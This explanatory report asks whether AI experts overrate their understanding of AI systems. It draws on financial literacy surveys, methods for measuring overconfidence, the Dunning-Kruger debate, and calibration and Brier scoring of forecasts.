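# Do AI experts overrate their understanding of AI systems? Self-rated and tested knowledge, compared with financial literacy

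## The question, and how surveys measure financial literacy

Research on financial literacy compares what people know about money with what they think they know. In a typical survey, respondents take a short quiz on interest, inflation and investment risk, which measures their tested knowledge. They also rate their own financial knowledge on a scale. The confidence gap is the difference between this self-rating and the quiz score, once both are on a common scale. The FINRA Foundation's *Financial Capability in the United States* reports that in the 2024 round of the main American survey, 64 percent of adults rated their financial knowledge highly, while the average adult answered 3.3 of seven questions correctly.

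Researchers could make the same comparison for people who work with artificial intelligence. If a developer who has spent a year training an AI model says she understands it well, that is a self-rating. Testing her understanding requires questions whose answers she can't look up but someone else can establish, such as which of twenty requests the model will refuse, how far its exam score will drop if someone rewords the questions, and what next year's version will be able to do that this one can't. Very few researchers have collected both self-ratings and test results from AI experts. Most have collected only one, so the interpretation of a study depends a lot on which one it was and who provided it.

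The method of comparing self-rated with tested knowledge is easiest to see in finance, where the questions are simple, the samples are very large, and the main survey has run since 2009.

### The three standard questions

Much research on financial literacy relies on three questions by the economists Annamaria Lusardi and Olivia Mitchell, which researchers call the Big Three. *Financial literacy and financial well-being* (Lusardi and Streeter, 2023) gives the wording and analyses the answers of 27,118 American adults from 2021.

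The first question is about interest. If you leave $100 in a savings account at 2 percent a year for five years, will you have more than $102, exactly $102, or less than $102? The correct answer is more than $102, because the account holds 100 × 1.02⁵, or about $110.41, after five years. "Exactly $102" counts only one year's interest. The question is very easy, since even someone who ignores compounding and adds $2 a year gets $110 and picks the right answer. Of the respondents, 69.4 percent answered correctly, 14.2 percent chose a wrong answer and 15.4 percent chose "do not know".

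The second question is about inflation. If your savings earn 1 percent a year and prices rise 2 percent, will you be able to buy more than today, the same amount, or less after a year? Savings of $100 would grow to $101, but goods that cost $100 today would cost $102, so your money would buy about 1 percent less. Just over half of respondents got this right, in a year when American inflation was climbing.

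The third is a true-or-false statement that a single company's stock usually gives a safer return than a stock mutual fund. It's false, because a fund spreads the money over many companies, so the failure of one costs little. More than 45 percent said they didn't know.

Only 28.5 percent got all three right. Someone guessing at random would do so about one time in eighteen (two questions have three options each and one has two), so the questions do distinguish people with very elementary financial knowledge from those without it. They also have an undisputed answer key, which is missing for many of the interesting questions an examiner might ask an AI developer about her own model.

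### The longer test and the 1-to-7 rating

These figures come from the National Financial Capability Study. The FINRA Foundation, the educational arm of the self-regulatory body for American brokers, has run it every three years since 2009. According to *The FINRA Foundation's National Financial Capability Study* (Valdes, Mottola and colleagues, 2025), the first quiz had the Big Three plus a question on mortgages and one on bond prices, and every wave since has included these five. The organisers added a question on compound debt in 2015 and one on probability in 2021.

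The 2024 wave, the latest, reached 25,539 adults. These were the results:

| Topic | What the respondent has to know | Correct | Wrong | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | $100 at 2% grows to more than $102 in five years | 69% | 14% | 16% |
| Mortgage | A 15-year loan costs more per month than a 30-year one, but less interest in total | 69% | 9% | 22% |
| Inflation | Savings that grow more slowly than prices buy less | 58% | 18% | 23% |
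| Risk | One company's stock is not safer than a fund | 41% | 11% | 47% |
| Probability | Which of several figures is the highest chance of a disease | 35% | 28% | 36% |
| Compound debt | How fast an unpaid loan at 20% doubles | 29% | 41% | 30% |
| Bond prices | They fall when interest rates rise | 25% | 33% | 42% |

Four percent of adults got all seven questions right. On average, people answered 3.3 correctly and 1.5 wrongly, and said "don't know" to the other 2.2.

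The "don't know" column is a small measure of self-knowledge within the test. About four in five of the people who missed the risk question said they didn't know the answer. In the debt question, as CBS News gives it, you owe $1,000 at 20 percent a year, compounded annually, pay nothing off, and have to say how long the debt takes to double. The balance grows to $1,200, $1,440, $1,728 and then $2,074, so it doubles during the fourth year, and the right choice is "2 to 4 years". Only about two in five of those who missed this question said they didn't know, and the rest picked a wrong answer. Most people can tell that they've never learned what a mutual fund does, but everybody has come across debt, and that familiarity seems to be enough for them to choose an answer.

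The self-rating is a single question, "how would you assess your overall financial knowledge?", answered on a scale from 1, "very low", to 7, "very high". Asaad (2015), in *Financial literacy and financial behavior*, reports the distribution for 2012. Fewer than one in ten of those who answered chose 1, 2 or 3; about 15 percent chose 4; 34 percent chose 5, the most common answer; and 14 percent chose 7. The mean was 5.15 in 2012 and, according to Lusardi and Streeter, 5.1 in 2021.

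The self-rating of 5.1 out of 7 can't be compared directly with the quiz score of 3.3 out of 7, because the two scales measure different things. A person who marks 5 may mean that she knows a bit more than her neighbours, or that she pays her bills on time and has never been in trouble, not that she expects to answer five questions correctly. Comparing the two numbers requires putting them on one scale, and different ways of doing that give different results.

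### Who overrates and who underrates

Self-ratings partly track test results. In 2024, the FINRA Foundation found that among the 64 percent of people who rated themselves 5 or higher, 49 percent got the risk question right and 32 percent got the debt question right. Subtracting this group from the total implies scores of roughly 27 and 24 percent for everyone else. The confident group did clearly better on risk and slightly better on debt, but fewer than half of them got each question right. A companion survey of people who own investments found a similar pattern. The Akron Legal News reported that the 56 percent who rated their investing knowledge high got the most questions right, but 51 percent of them couldn't identify the warning signs of fraud.

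*Too Sure to Be Safe* (Carbó-Valverde, Cuadros-Solas and Rodríguez-Fernández, 2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between self-rating and quiz score in a March 2025 survey of 1,003 financially vulnerable adults in Spain, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. The lowest-scoring quarter rated themselves 2.8 out of 5 on average, and the highest-scoring quarter 3.0. The correlation is hard to interpret because the paper describes the test both as three standard questions and as fourteen items, each scored from 0 to 10 for "correctness and confidence". If the quiz score includes confidence, the correlation isn't between knowledge and confidence, and it's hard to say what the correlation would be if the score measured only knowledge. The sample also leaves out well-off people, and a narrower range of people tends to lower a correlation.

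Most people in the same survey did not overrate themselves. Carbó-Valverde and colleagues sorted people into quarters by score and by self-rating, and counted 36 percent as overraters, 38 percent as underraters and about 23 percent as well matched. In the lowest-scoring quarter, 74 percent were overraters, while the highest-scoring quarter had almost none. Part of this pattern follows from the method, because someone who scores in the top quarter cannot have a self-rating in a higher one.

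Asaad's analysis of the 2012 American data also found more underconfidence than overconfidence. She split people at the average for both tested knowledge and confidence. About 28 percent were high on both and 20 percent low on both. Around a third had high knowledge and low confidence, while only about 10 percent had low knowledge and high confidence. But these results depend on the cut-off. Because the average self-rating was 5.15, a person who marked a 5 was placed in the "low confidence" group, even though 5 is above the middle of the scale and the FINRA Foundation counts it as a high mark. The same answers can therefore support both the claim that "most Americans have inflated views of their financial knowledge", which compares people's self-ratings with their quiz results, and the claim that "underconfidence is more common than overconfidence", which compares people with one another.

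The average gap between self-rated and tested financial knowledge can disappear among better-educated people. In *Assessing the relative need and demand for financial education programs*, Davis, Richardson and Seligman (2023) asked 2,487 graduate students at a large American public university system to take a twelve-question quiz and rate their own knowledge from 1 to 7. The students answered 65 percent of the questions correctly and rated themselves 4.7 on average. By the researchers' measure, the average student was slightly underconfident. Only 14 percent of those invited took the survey, so the respondents may have been more conscientious than other graduate students.

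Test scores differ widely across social groups, but self-ratings barely differ. In Lusardi and Streeter's data, 45 percent of Asian respondents, 33 percent of white respondents, about 20 percent of Hispanic respondents and fewer than 12 percent of Black respondents answered all of the Big Three questions correctly. Their mean self-ratings were 5.1, 5.1, 4.9 and 5.0, respectively. The pattern is similar but weaker for education. College graduates were over three times as likely as high-school graduates to get all three right, while their self-ratings differed much less. So when researchers find the largest confidence gaps among the least knowledgeable groups, the variation in those gaps comes mostly from differences in test scores.

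The gap between men and women is harder to interpret. Close to 38 percent of men and 19.7 percent of women got all three questions right, but women were also much more likely to choose "do not know", which Lusardi and Streeter attribute to less confidence as well as less knowledge. Someone who chooses "do not know" but would have guessed correctly gets no credit, so test scores partly reflect confidence even when the scoring is accurate.

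In the 2021 survey, people over 65 did far better than those under 35. But after a survey of 1,200 people between 58 and 101, the president of the FINRA Foundation (2020) said that financial knowledge declines at older ages while confidence in it does not.

Quadria and Lacombe (2026) report the finding most relevant to experts in *Perception Bias in the Financial Knowledge of American Adults*, which uses the 2018 wave. They estimated the self-rating that a person's quiz score would predict, and treated the difference between the actual and predicted ratings as bias. They expected financial education to reduce this bias, but people who had taken a course, at school or at work, overrated their overall knowledge more than people who hadn't. Quadria and Lacombe suspect that the courses don't work very well. Another possible explanation is that people learn things in a course that six elementary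 questions don't cover, and are partly right to rate themselves higher. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the same ambiguity will arise with anyone whose training is broader than the test.

### Numeracy is a separate thing

Numeracy is skill with numbers, proportions and probabilities, while financial knowledge includes knowing what a bond is or what inflation does to savings. A physicist can be very numerate and still know little about finance. To work out why bond prices fall when interest rates rise, for example, a physicist would also need to know that a bond pays a fixed sum and that investors can buy newer bonds that pay more.

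The standard quizzes don't clearly separate financial knowledge from numeracy. Lusardi and Streeter label the interest question a measure of numeracy. The probability question, which Tower Federal Credit Union quotes, is also a numeracy item and has no financial content: which of several options "indicates the highest probability of getting a particular disease?"

Like financial knowledge, numeracy has both tested and self-rated scales, so a reader has to check which one a study used. For the self-rated scale in the American survey, people rate their agreement with the statement "I am pretty good at math" from 1 to 7. In 2012, by Asaad's figures, 40 percent gave the top answer and the mean was 5.57, higher than the mean for financial knowledge. The survey added the tested version, the probability question, in 2021, when 36 percent of adults got it right. In 2024, 35 percent did.

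This matters for another result of Quadria and Lacombe, that people with "higher perceived math ability" overrate their financial knowledge more. Nobody tested the respondents' maths, so the result doesn't show that people who are good at maths are overconfident about money. It links one self-rating to another, and some of the link could come from a habit of marking high on seven-point scales. The same applies to willingness to take financial risks, which was also self-reported and also went with overrating.

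### The trend since 2009

The average score on the five original questions fell from 3.0 correct in 2009 to 2.6 in 2021, according to Valdes and colleagues, and the share of people with at least four right fell from 42 to 32 percent. That share was still 32 percent in 2024, partly because more people answered the inflation question correctly. Correct answers to that question rose by five points between 2021 and 2024, and by ten among adults under 35, who had just lived through the first high inflation of their lives. TIAA Institute's *A decade of tracking financial literacy in America* (2026) reports that the average on a different test, with 28 questions, was 47 percent, the lowest in the ten years of that survey.

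Self-ratings held up for longer, with a mean of 5.15 in 2012 and 5.1 in 2021. They then seem to have dropped. About 73 percent of the 2012 sample chose 5 or higher, according to Asaad's counts, compared with 64 percent in 2024.

With scores falling and self-ratings steady, one would expect the gap between them to widen from 2009 to 2018, and Kyoung Tae Kim, Sherman Hanna and Sunwoo Lee found partial evidence that it did. According to Ohio State University's summary of their work, the share of people who rated themselves above average but scored below it rose from about 15 percent in 2009 to about 21 percent in 2015, and stayed there in 2018. The overall level of overconfidence fluctuated with no clear trend. People also answered "don't know" more often over the same years, which is odd if they were becoming more overconfident, and Hanna said this needs more research.

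Smartphones may explain a good part of the fall in financial literacy scores between 2009 and 2021. Valdes and colleagues attribute 75 percent of the fall to extra "don't know" answers, and over the same period the share of respondents who took the survey on a smartphone rose from zero to 55 percent. In *Is Financial Literacy Really Declining?*, Burke, Urban and Valdes (2026) randomly assigned 5,200 adults who had both a phone and a larger device to use one or the other. The phone group got 3 percent fewer questions right, said "don't know" 11 percent more often, and was 49 percent more likely to spend three seconds or less on at least one question. People who would respond only by phone scored considerably lower.

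Burke and colleagues calculate two bounds from this. If everyone who used a phone in 2021 would have taken the survey in 2009 anyway, the device itself explains 23 percent of the decline. If none of them would have, phones explain 83 percent, mostly by bringing in new people who know less. The true share is probably somewhere in between. Hurrying presumably affects a one-tap self-rating less than a quiz answer, though the experiment didn't test this. If so, phones would have widened the measured confidence gap without any change in what people knew or believed about themselves.

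Other details of the procedure affect results about as much. *I Am So Tired! I Don't Know What to Do!*, a randomised study on the Bank of Canada's site, shows that moving the questions to the end of a survey lowers results by 5 to 15 percent. In 2012, a panel recruited by random sampling answered an average of 3.3 of the five American questions correctly, compared with 2.9 in the main survey, which relies on volunteers from online panels. These differences are as large as the supposed decline over twelve years. Any single figure for the level of financial literacy is therefore uncertain, though comparisons between groups within one wave are more reliable.

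### What goes with a large gap

People who score well on the quiz tend to handle money better. In the 2021 edition of the FINRA Foundation's *Financial Capability in the United States*, 52 percent of high scorers who had not yet retired had tried to work out how much they would need for retirement, compared with 29 percent of low scorers. Only 20 percent of high scorers had used payday loans, pawn shops or similar expensive borrowing in the past five years, compared with 41 percent of low scorers.

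Asaad found that confidence was associated with recommended behaviour at every level of knowledge. Compared with people who had low scores and low confidence, low scorers with high confidence had about 1.13 times the odds of having checked their credit report, and high scorers with low confidence had about 1.29 times the odds. This fits earlier work, which Asaad and Quadria and Lacombe both cite, linking self-rated and misjudged knowledge to retirement planning. People who feel able to do a task are more likely to do it. But low scorers with high confidence were also more prone to costly borrowing, such as loans secured by their cars. Confidence seems to help people get routine tasks done, but to hurt them in decisions they can misjudge.

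Carbó-Valverde and colleagues found the same link with high-cost borrowing in Spain, and also a link with higher self-reported tolerance for risk. *Financial Literacy Blind Spots and Financial Preparedness among College Students* (Kakar, Daniels and colleagues, 2025) found that American college students with a gap between perceived and actual knowledge were less likely to be able to cover a $400 emergency. The FINRA Foundation found that investors guided by social media got 42 percent of an investment quiz right, while 63 percent of them rated their knowledge high. They also reported much more exposure to fraud than other investors.

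Davis and colleagues told their graduate students their quiz scores, offered them the correct answers, and asked whether they'd like to attend a seminar on personal finance. About half said yes. The interested students had scored higher than the others (8.3 of 12, against 7.2) but rated themselves lower (4.6 against 4.8). Students who rated themselves high and scored low were the least interested, even though they had just seen their scores. If something similar holds for AI experts, those who would benefit most from a test of their understanding would be the least likely to ask for one.

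These findings are all correlations. Causation could easily run the other way, or a third factor such as income could explain both overconfidence and behaviour. The FINRA Foundation notes that people who had received financial education did better on its quiz, but that differences in education and employment might account for the whole gap. Following the same people over time helps somewhat. Valdes and colleagues cite one such study in which higher scores in 2012 predicted better retirement planning and resilience in 2018, after many controls. In another, of people over 50, scores on the Big Three had no significant relation to later changes in wealth. A meta-analysis, *The relationships of financial literacy* (2023), found a weaker link between knowledge and behaviour in data that follow people over time than in one-off surveys. The randomised experiments on phones and question order do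 establish causal effects on the measurement of knowledge, but they don't test the consequences of knowledge.

### The AI terms

A language model is the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. They choose the data and the training procedure, but they don't write the model's behaviour line by line, and they often find out what it can do by trying it. So building a model doesn't prove that someone understands it, whereas building a bridge might.

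A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI models, such as several hundred programming problems with an automatic check of each solution. An evaluation is any organised attempt to find out what a model can do or tends to do. It may include benchmarks, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, or trials in which people work with the model's help. A capability forecast is a dated prediction of what AI systems will be able to do, usually with a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that some model will solve nine in ten of those programming problems by the end of next year. Anyone can check on that date whether the prediction came true, so forecasts are the closest equivalent in AI to a quiz with an answer key.

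In this report, a developer is someone who builds or trains AI models, including the researchers who study them inside the companies. "Software developer" always means a programmer who only uses AI tools to write software. Software developers can misjudge how a tool affects their own work, which is different from misjudging how well they understand the model inside it. An evaluator is someone who tests models, whether for the company that made them, a government or an independent organisation. A forecaster is anyone who puts dates and probabilities on future AI capabilities. Some forecasters are domain experts, chosen for what they know about AI. Others are superforecasters, chosen for a record of accurate predictions on any subject, and may know very little about AI. The same person can be both a developer and a forecaster, and may not judge herself equally well in both roles.

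## How the gap between confidence and knowledge is calculated, and when it is an artefact

Suppose a company asks one of its developers to predict which of twenty requests its model will refuse, and then asks her how well she did. She could be overconfident in three ways. If she thinks she predicted 16 correctly but got only 12 right, she has overestimated her performance. If she thinks she did better than 90 percent of her colleagues but did better than only half, she has overplaced herself. If she gives ranges that she is 90 percent sure of, such as "the model refuses between 20 and 25 percent of requests like these", and only half of the ranges contain the true figure, her beliefs are overprecise.

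The distinction comes from Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, who found that psychologists had been using one word for all three. About 64 percent of the empirical studies of overconfidence had examined overestimation, 31 percent overprecision and 5 percent overplacement, and researchers mostly assumed that the three had the same causes. To see whether they go together, Moore and Healy had 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. After every quiz, participants estimated their own score and the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant. Overestimation is the believed score minus the actual one. The formula for overplacement is longer:

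overplacement = (believed own score − believed score of the other person) − (actual own score − actual score of the other person)

The second bracket is there because someone who thinks she did better than others, and did, isn't overconfident. These were the averages:

| Quizzes | Actual score | Believed score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
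| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On the hard quizzes, participants thought they had answered about twice as many questions correctly as they had, yet they underestimated their scores relative to other people's by more than one question. On the easy quizzes, they slightly underestimated their scores and slightly overestimated their rank. They were overprecise, or too certain of their estimates, at every level of difficulty. A person can be overprecise and still underestimate themselves, for example by being certain that they got four questions right when they got six.

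Larger surveys show the same separation. *Do opinion leaders know more?* reports a survey in which 2,022 Germans judged nine statements about agricultural issues. Of the 1,045 people who were too confident in their answers, 19.3 percent thought they had got fewer right than half the population. Someone who overestimates herself on one task may also not do so on the next. Li (2024) compared people's overconfidence in baseball forecasts, pattern puzzles and guesses of weight, and found that overestimation and overplacement were not stable across the tasks, though overprecision might be, depending on how the researcher asks. So an AI expert's overconfidence about next year's benchmark scores is weak evidence about her judgement of how today's model behaves.

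The 1-to-7 self-rating in the financial surveys doesn't measure any of these cleanly. Respondents aren't asked how many questions they got right, so the rating can't reveal overestimation. They also don't give a probability or range, so it can't reveal overprecision. It can reveal overplacement if they read "very high" as "higher than most people", but only roughly, because the question doesn't mention other people.

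### Ways of scoring the gap

When people have estimated their own test score, the gap is their estimate minus their actual score. In *Choosing Complexity* (2026), participants took a test of pattern puzzles with a maximum score of 11 and guessed how many they had solved. Most guesses were within two points of the actual score, with about as many too low as too high, though one participant guessed nine points too high. The method only requires the estimate and the score to be in the same unit. Its weakness is that people with a perfect score can't guess too high and people with a score of zero can't guess too low.

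A 1-to-7 rating and a quiz score have no common unit, so researchers often standardise both. They subtract the group's mean from each person's value and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group is spread:

z = (person's value − group mean) / standard deviation

gap = z of the self-rating − z of the test score

Standardising self-rated and tested knowledge puts them on one scale, but it forces the average gap to be zero. If everyone in the sample had rated themselves a point higher, no one's gap would change. A standardised difference can therefore identify people who are more confident than their peers, but it can't show that a whole profession is overconfident, which is the more interesting possibility with AI developers.

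Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, points out that nobody has shown that the steps on the 1-to-7 financial self-rating scale are equal. Moving from 4 to 5 may take much less knowledge than moving from 6 to 7, but subtraction treats them as equal.

The four-group method, which Asaad used on the 2012 American data, splits people into high and low on each measure instead of subtracting one measure from the other, and classes those with a high rating and a low score as overconfident. *The association between financial literacy confidence and financial satisfaction* (2022) uses similar categories, including "overconfident poor performers" and "underconfident high performers". The groups are easy to explain, but their sizes depend on the cut-offs, as Asaad's results showed, and on how well the two measures correlate. If both measures follow a bell curve, correlate at 0.3 and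 are split at the median, about 20 percent of people will land in the overconfident group and 20 percent in the underconfident one, even if the sample as a whole has no bias. With a correlation of 0.8, there would still be about 10 percent in each.

The residual method starts from a regression, a line that predicts the self-rating from the test score:

predicted self-rating = a + b × test score

residual = actual self-rating − predicted self-rating

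A positive residual means that a person rates herself higher than others with the same score. Quadria and Lacombe, whose financial education results appear earlier, argue for this method over taking the difference because it isolates the part of confidence that knowledge leaves unexplained. They use a regression for ordered answers, which doesn't require the seven steps of the rating scale to be equally spaced. But the method makes the residuals average zero, so "overestimates her knowledge" in their paper can only mean "rates herself higher than people with her score".

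The residual also includes any real knowledge that a short quiz misses, and that knowledge then looks like bias. This was the problem with the people who had taken a finance course. It may also explain why Quadria and Lacombe found, contrary to what they expected from theory, that older, richer and better-educated people all "overestimated" themselves.

The methods can disagree completely about the same people. Here are four invented ones, in a group where the self-rating and the test correlate at 0.3:

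| Person | Test (z) | Self-rating (z) | Standardised difference | Four groups, split at the mean | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1.5 | −0.45 | +1.05 | Low on both | 0 |
| Ben | +0.2 | +1.2 | +1.0 | High on both | +1.14 |
| Carla | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | Overconfident | +0.13 |
| Dev | +1.5 | +0.45 | −1.05 | High on both | 0 |

Ana is the most overconfident of the four by the standardised difference, but her residual is ordinary. Under the four-group method, only Carla counts as overconfident, though she is close to average on everything.

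Asking for confidence question by question avoids the problem of scales. After each answer, the respondent states the probability that it is right, and the gap is

overconfidence = average stated probability − share of answers that were right

If a respondent is 80 percent sure of her answers on average and 65 percent of them are right, the gap is 15 points. Unlike the standardised measures, this one can show that everybody in a group is overconfident. But according to Moore and Healy, it mixes overestimation with overprecision. One classic question was whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Being too sure that you got it right (overestimation) is the same as being too sure that absinthe is a liqueur (overprecision), so the answers can't separate the two errors. About 74 percent of the studies of overestimation had used this design. It would help to ask respondents to estimate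 their total score as well as the probability that each answer is right.

### Regression to the mean

Ana's gap of 1.05 is what anyone should expect of a person with her score. If two standardised measures correlate at r, the best prediction of one is r times the other. With a correlation of 0.3, people who score 1.5 standard deviations below the mean on the test have an expected self-rating of

0.3 × (−1.5) = −0.45

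and an expected gap of −0.45 − (−1.5) = 1.05. People like Dev, at 1.5 above the mean, have an expected gap of −1.05. The low scorers look conceited and the high scorers look modest, although the group as a whole has no bias. In general the expected gap is −(1 − r) × z of the test score, which disappears only when the correlation is perfect.

This is regression to the mean. People with extreme values on one measure tend to have less extreme values on any other measure imperfectly related to it. The simplest cause is luck. The lowest scorers on a short quiz include a disproportionate number of people who had a bad day or happened to get questions they couldn't answer, and their self-ratings don't reflect that bad luck.

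Sorting people by self-rating instead of test score shows the artefact. People who rate themselves 1.5 standard deviations above the mean have an expected test score only 0.45 above it, a gap of +1.05, while those who rate themselves 1.5 below the mean have a gap of −1.05. The same data therefore support both "the ignorant overrate themselves" and "the confident overrate themselves", depending on which measure the analyst sorts by.

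A low correlation can still be bad news about self-knowledge. Part of it comes from noise in the measures, and there is a standard correction for that:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the rating)

Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in a measure that isn't noise. If the quiz has a reliability of 0.5 and the self-rating 0.7, the correlation between them would be only 0.59 even if people had perfect insight into their relative standing. An observed correlation of 0.3 would then imply a true correlation of about 0.51, meaning that people know something about where they stand, but not much. This limited insight applies to high scorers as well as low scorers, but a chart of gaps by test score makes it look like a failing specific to low scorers.

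### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested Cornell undergraduates on logic, grammar and the ability to recognise humour, and asked them how they had done. They sorted the students into quarters by score. The bottom quarter stood on average at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that people need the same skills to do a task well as to recognise that they have done it badly, so someone with a weak grasp of grammar can't see her own mistakes.

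The 12 in this result follows from arithmetic, because the bottom quarter of any group averages about the 12th percentile. If every student had guessed a little above average, regardless of their score, every quarter would have placed itself somewhere around the 60th percentile. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller raised a similar objection in 2002. They combined regression to the mean with people's well-known tendency to think they are better than average (in one survey, 94 percent of college professors did). Regression alone makes the errors at the top and bottom equally large. Optimism increases the overestimation at the bottom and reduces the underestimation at the top, which produces the lopsided chart that Kruger and Dunning published.

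Other researchers have since produced the chart without assuming any psychological effect. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) describes a simulation that produced it from two random variables with a correlation of 0.19. *You're probably overestimating how well you understand* quotes an analysis by the website ClearerThinking that gets the usual pattern from two assumptions. One is that people guess their skill to be closer to the average than it is, which can be rational for someone with little evidence about her own skill. Gaze (2023), a mathematics lecturer who worked on such simulations, concludes that the original experiment showed only that most people think they are better than average. The objection has spread slowly. *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression* (2021), a statistics blog post,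 notes that critics had by then been making it in leading journals for nearly twenty years.

Magnus and Peresetsky explain the pattern by the limits of the scale. A student who usually gets 95 out of 100 has little room to guess too high and plenty to guess too low. They asked 665 economics students in Moscow to predict their exam grades, with a bonus point for coming within three points, and fitted a model in which each prediction is the true grade plus random noise, cut off near 0 and 100. The model reproduces the pattern, and they call the fit near-perfect. But it fits that closely only if the noise has a standard deviation of about 30 points, while the standard deviation of the students' actual errors was about 12 or 13. The limits of the scale must contribute something, but they seem unlikely to explain everything in a class whose average grade was 40.

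Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for patterns that regression to the mean wouldn't produce. If low scorers are worse at judging themselves, their self-ratings should scatter more widely around the regression line than those of high scorers, and the line should curve, because self-ratings would track ability less closely at the bottom. They gave 929 people an intelligence test and asked them to rate their own intelligence. How far self-ratings fell from the line barely correlated with test score (−0.05), and the line was straight.

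Hiller objects to how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted self-ratings into IQ scores. Participants rated themselves against other people on a 25-point scale, and a mark of 20 was converted to an IQ of 135, the 99th percentile. Someone who marks 20 out of 25 more likely means that she is around the 80th percentile, or an IQ of about 112. Hiller argues that the conversion exaggerated the errors of high scorers and hid some of the errors of low scorers, but he didn't reanalyse the data. *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect*, a reply to Hiller, reports a reanalysis using the conversion he recommended, which again found no evidence for the effect.

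Defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect have better evidence than the original chart. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, Dunning (2022) cites a study that grouped economics students by their grades in earlier courses, then compared their predicted and actual scores on a new exam. Because the groups were based on earlier grades, bad luck on the exam couldn't both put a student in the bottom group and widen her gap. The effect shrank somewhat but survived. He also cites a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation. Of the 36 who failed, only three realised it before they saw a video of themselves. Dunning argues that the misjudgement is real whether its cause is psychological or statistical. But to show that the weak students had less insight than the strong ones, we would also need to know how many of the 59 who passed believed they had failed.

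The most direct test is by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*. They repeated the grammar and logic studies online with 3,515 and 3,543 people, enough to examine each score separately instead of grouping people into quarters. Participants answered 20 questions and estimated how many they had got right. In grammar they averaged 10.2 and guessed 12.5; in logic they averaged 9.5 and guessed 10.9. The researchers then compared two models of how people make these estimates. In both, people start with a belief about their ability and update it by judging, sometimes wrongly, whether each answer was right. One model gives everyone the same rate of misjudgement, while the other lets the rate fall as the score rises, as Kruger and Dunning's explanation requires.

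The second model fitted better in both studies, and the statistical evidence for it is strong. In the best fit for grammar, someone with no correct answers misjudges 45 percent of their answers, which is close to chance, and someone with a perfect score misjudges 35 percent. For logic, the figures are 50 and 35 percent. So even high scorers were not very good judges of their own answers. Letting the misjudgment rate vary with score also reduced the squared error by only about 1 percent in grammar and 1.6 percent in logic.

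*Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect* (Gignac, 2024) analysed two samples of about the same size on the same two subjects, and found that the effect added at most 7 to 9 percentile points of overestimation. Only about 0.2 percent of participants were affected, and all of them scored no better than guessing. These results are compatible with those of Jansen and colleagues. Low scorers probably have somewhat less insight into their answers, but most of the slope in the famous chart has other causes.

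Recent studies disagree about the Dunning-Kruger effect. Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, found it in a British birth cohort, measuring ability with 18 tests at ages 5, 10 and 16, which removes much of the noise. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* reports the result its title states. PsyPost's *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* reports that people who know little about politics generally admit it. According to the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*, a study in *Psychological Review* found that people of high ability tend to be the most overconfident once the statistics are corrected. If that result holds up, it would matter more for AI experts than the original effect, which concerns people who score lowest on a test.

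One of Dunning's examples fits experts better than the popular version of his theory does. He asked people how much £100 in a bond would be worth after 20 years at 5 percent interest, compounded annually. The answer is £265. People who assume that money grows in a straight line say £200, and they are quite confident because they have applied their rule correctly. People without a rule know that they are guessing. Someone with a detailed but wrong theory of how an AI model works would be confident for the same reason as the people who said £200.

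### Calibration, intervals and the Brier score

Forecasts that come with probabilities need no separate self-rating, because the probability already shows how sure the forecaster is. Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions about what AI models will do by the end of the year. She gives five of them a probability of 90 percent and the other five 60 percent. Three predictions in each set come true.

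A calibration curve plots the stated probability of predictions against the share that came true. Perfect calibration follows the diagonal, where predictions given a 60 percent probability come true 60 percent of the time. This forecaster is on the diagonal at 60 percent but far below it at 90 percent, where only 60 percent of her predictions came true. Her average probability was 75 percent and her success rate was 60 percent, so she was overconfident by 15 points, all of it from her 90 percent predictions. This is weak evidence because she made only five predictions at each level. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see three or fewer of five 90 percent predictions come true about 8 percent of the time, and more often if the predictions tend to fail together, as forecasts about AI progress may well do.

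The Brier score sums up accuracy in one number. For each prediction, take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average, and lower is better:

- Three predictions at 90 percent that came true: 3 × (0.9 − 1)² = 0.03
- Two at 90 percent that didn't: 2 × (0.9 − 0)² = 1.62
- Three at 60 percent that came true: 3 × (0.6 − 1)² = 0.48
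- Two at 60 percent that didn't: 2 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.72

The total is 2.85, so the score is 0.285. Someone who said 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, or 0.24 by saying 60 percent every time. More than half of the forecaster's total comes from two confident forecasts that were wrong.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. The person who said 60 percent every time was perfectly calibrated but gave no indication of which events would happen. A better forecaster might give 80 percent to five of the events, of which four happen, and 40 percent to the other five, of which two happen. She is equally well calibrated but also separates likely events from unlikely ones, and her Brier score is 0.20. Because the score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate events, a bad score doesn't prove overconfidence. A timid forecaster who puts everything near 50 percent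 also gets a mediocre score, so the calibration curve is needed to tell timidity from overconfidence.

Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score, where lower is better, by exaggerating their confidence. If you believe an event has a 70 percent chance, your expected score is 0.21 if you say so and 0.25 if you say 90 percent. Moore and Healy used a related rule to pay their participants, who earned $2 for putting all their confidence on the right quiz score and nothing for putting it all on a wrong one.

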